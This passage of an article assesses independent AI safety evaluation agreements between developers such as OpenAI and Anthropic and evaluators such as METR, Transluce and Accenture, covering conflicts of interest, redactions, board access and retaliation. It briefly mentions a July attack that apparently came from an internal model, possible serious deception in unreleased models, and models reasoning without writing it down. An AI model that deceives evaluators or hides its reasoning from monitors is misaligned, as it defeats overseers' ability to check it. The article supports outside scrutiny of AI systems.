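Accenture fails the first condition, which excludes organisations with other significant business with the developer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a multiyear partnership to sell AI services, plans to train 30,000 people on Claude, and a security product that runs on Claude. Accenture also expected its work with partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in a year. A harsh report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding for the evaluations in the long run, but Accenture would still have its other business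 with Anthropic.

METR does much better because it takes no payment for its assessments. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. The letter proposes disclosing conflicts, reducing them where possible and using more than one evaluator.

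OpenAI's four evaluators all work on related questions about alignment, monitoring and models' internal behaviour, whereas the letter calls for several organisations across a range of priority risks. Anthropic's evaluators cover a wider range of topics, but only one has broad access. If METR and another evaluator reached different conclusions about the same risk, readers would learn something they couldn't learn from either report alone, but the current agreements offer few chances for this to happen.

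The letter allows redactions only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and calls for a time limit on the process. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also lets OpenAI request redactions of "other non-public information". The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is even more restrictive. Developers run their most capable models internally before release, and the July attack came mostly from such a model. Under these terms, Transluce could find serious deception in one and be unable to publish the result.

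The full report will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. This meets the demand in the letter for unfiltered communication with a company's board. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI granted and refused, which gives OpenAI a small incentive to grant them and lets readers judge what Transluce was unable to see.

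The terms Transluce lists protect it less clearly against retaliation. OpenAI decides on every request for more access and approves each Transluce employee who takes part, although it can screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or the committee, but none of the terms guarantees it a second assessment after a damaging first one. The two sides intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce could lose that assessment while it is still writing its report.

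METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the fifth condition. The letter permits exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties, so two of Anthropic's exclusions, model architecture and legally privileged information, go beyond what it allows. Excluding privileged information is common in other kinds of inquiry, but excluding architecture is more debatable. Most risk assessments may not need architectural details, but an evaluator might need them to determine whether a model can do important reasoning without writing it down.

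AEF-1, the Forum's standard for operating conditions, turns some of these principles into terms that evaluators and developers can follow. METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report* in May, and SecureBio and Transluce were also early adopters. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI. Readers can then compare the pilot with other evaluations item by item, but using AEF-1 doesn't in itself mean that the access was good.

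### What has come out so far

The agreements began too late to affect OpenAI's latest release. The company launched GPT-6.2 in November, within days of naming the four evaluators and before any of them could have finished their work. Its outside capability tests still followed the older arrangement.

Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so its report is very unlikely to appear before mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months would end in mid-March if they began when OpenAI announced the agreement. The deepest outside work the public can read by the end of November therefore comes from earlier or separate arrangements: the investigation of the July attack, the summary of the monitoring pilot, and METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. In each case, the developer controlled part of what the public could read.
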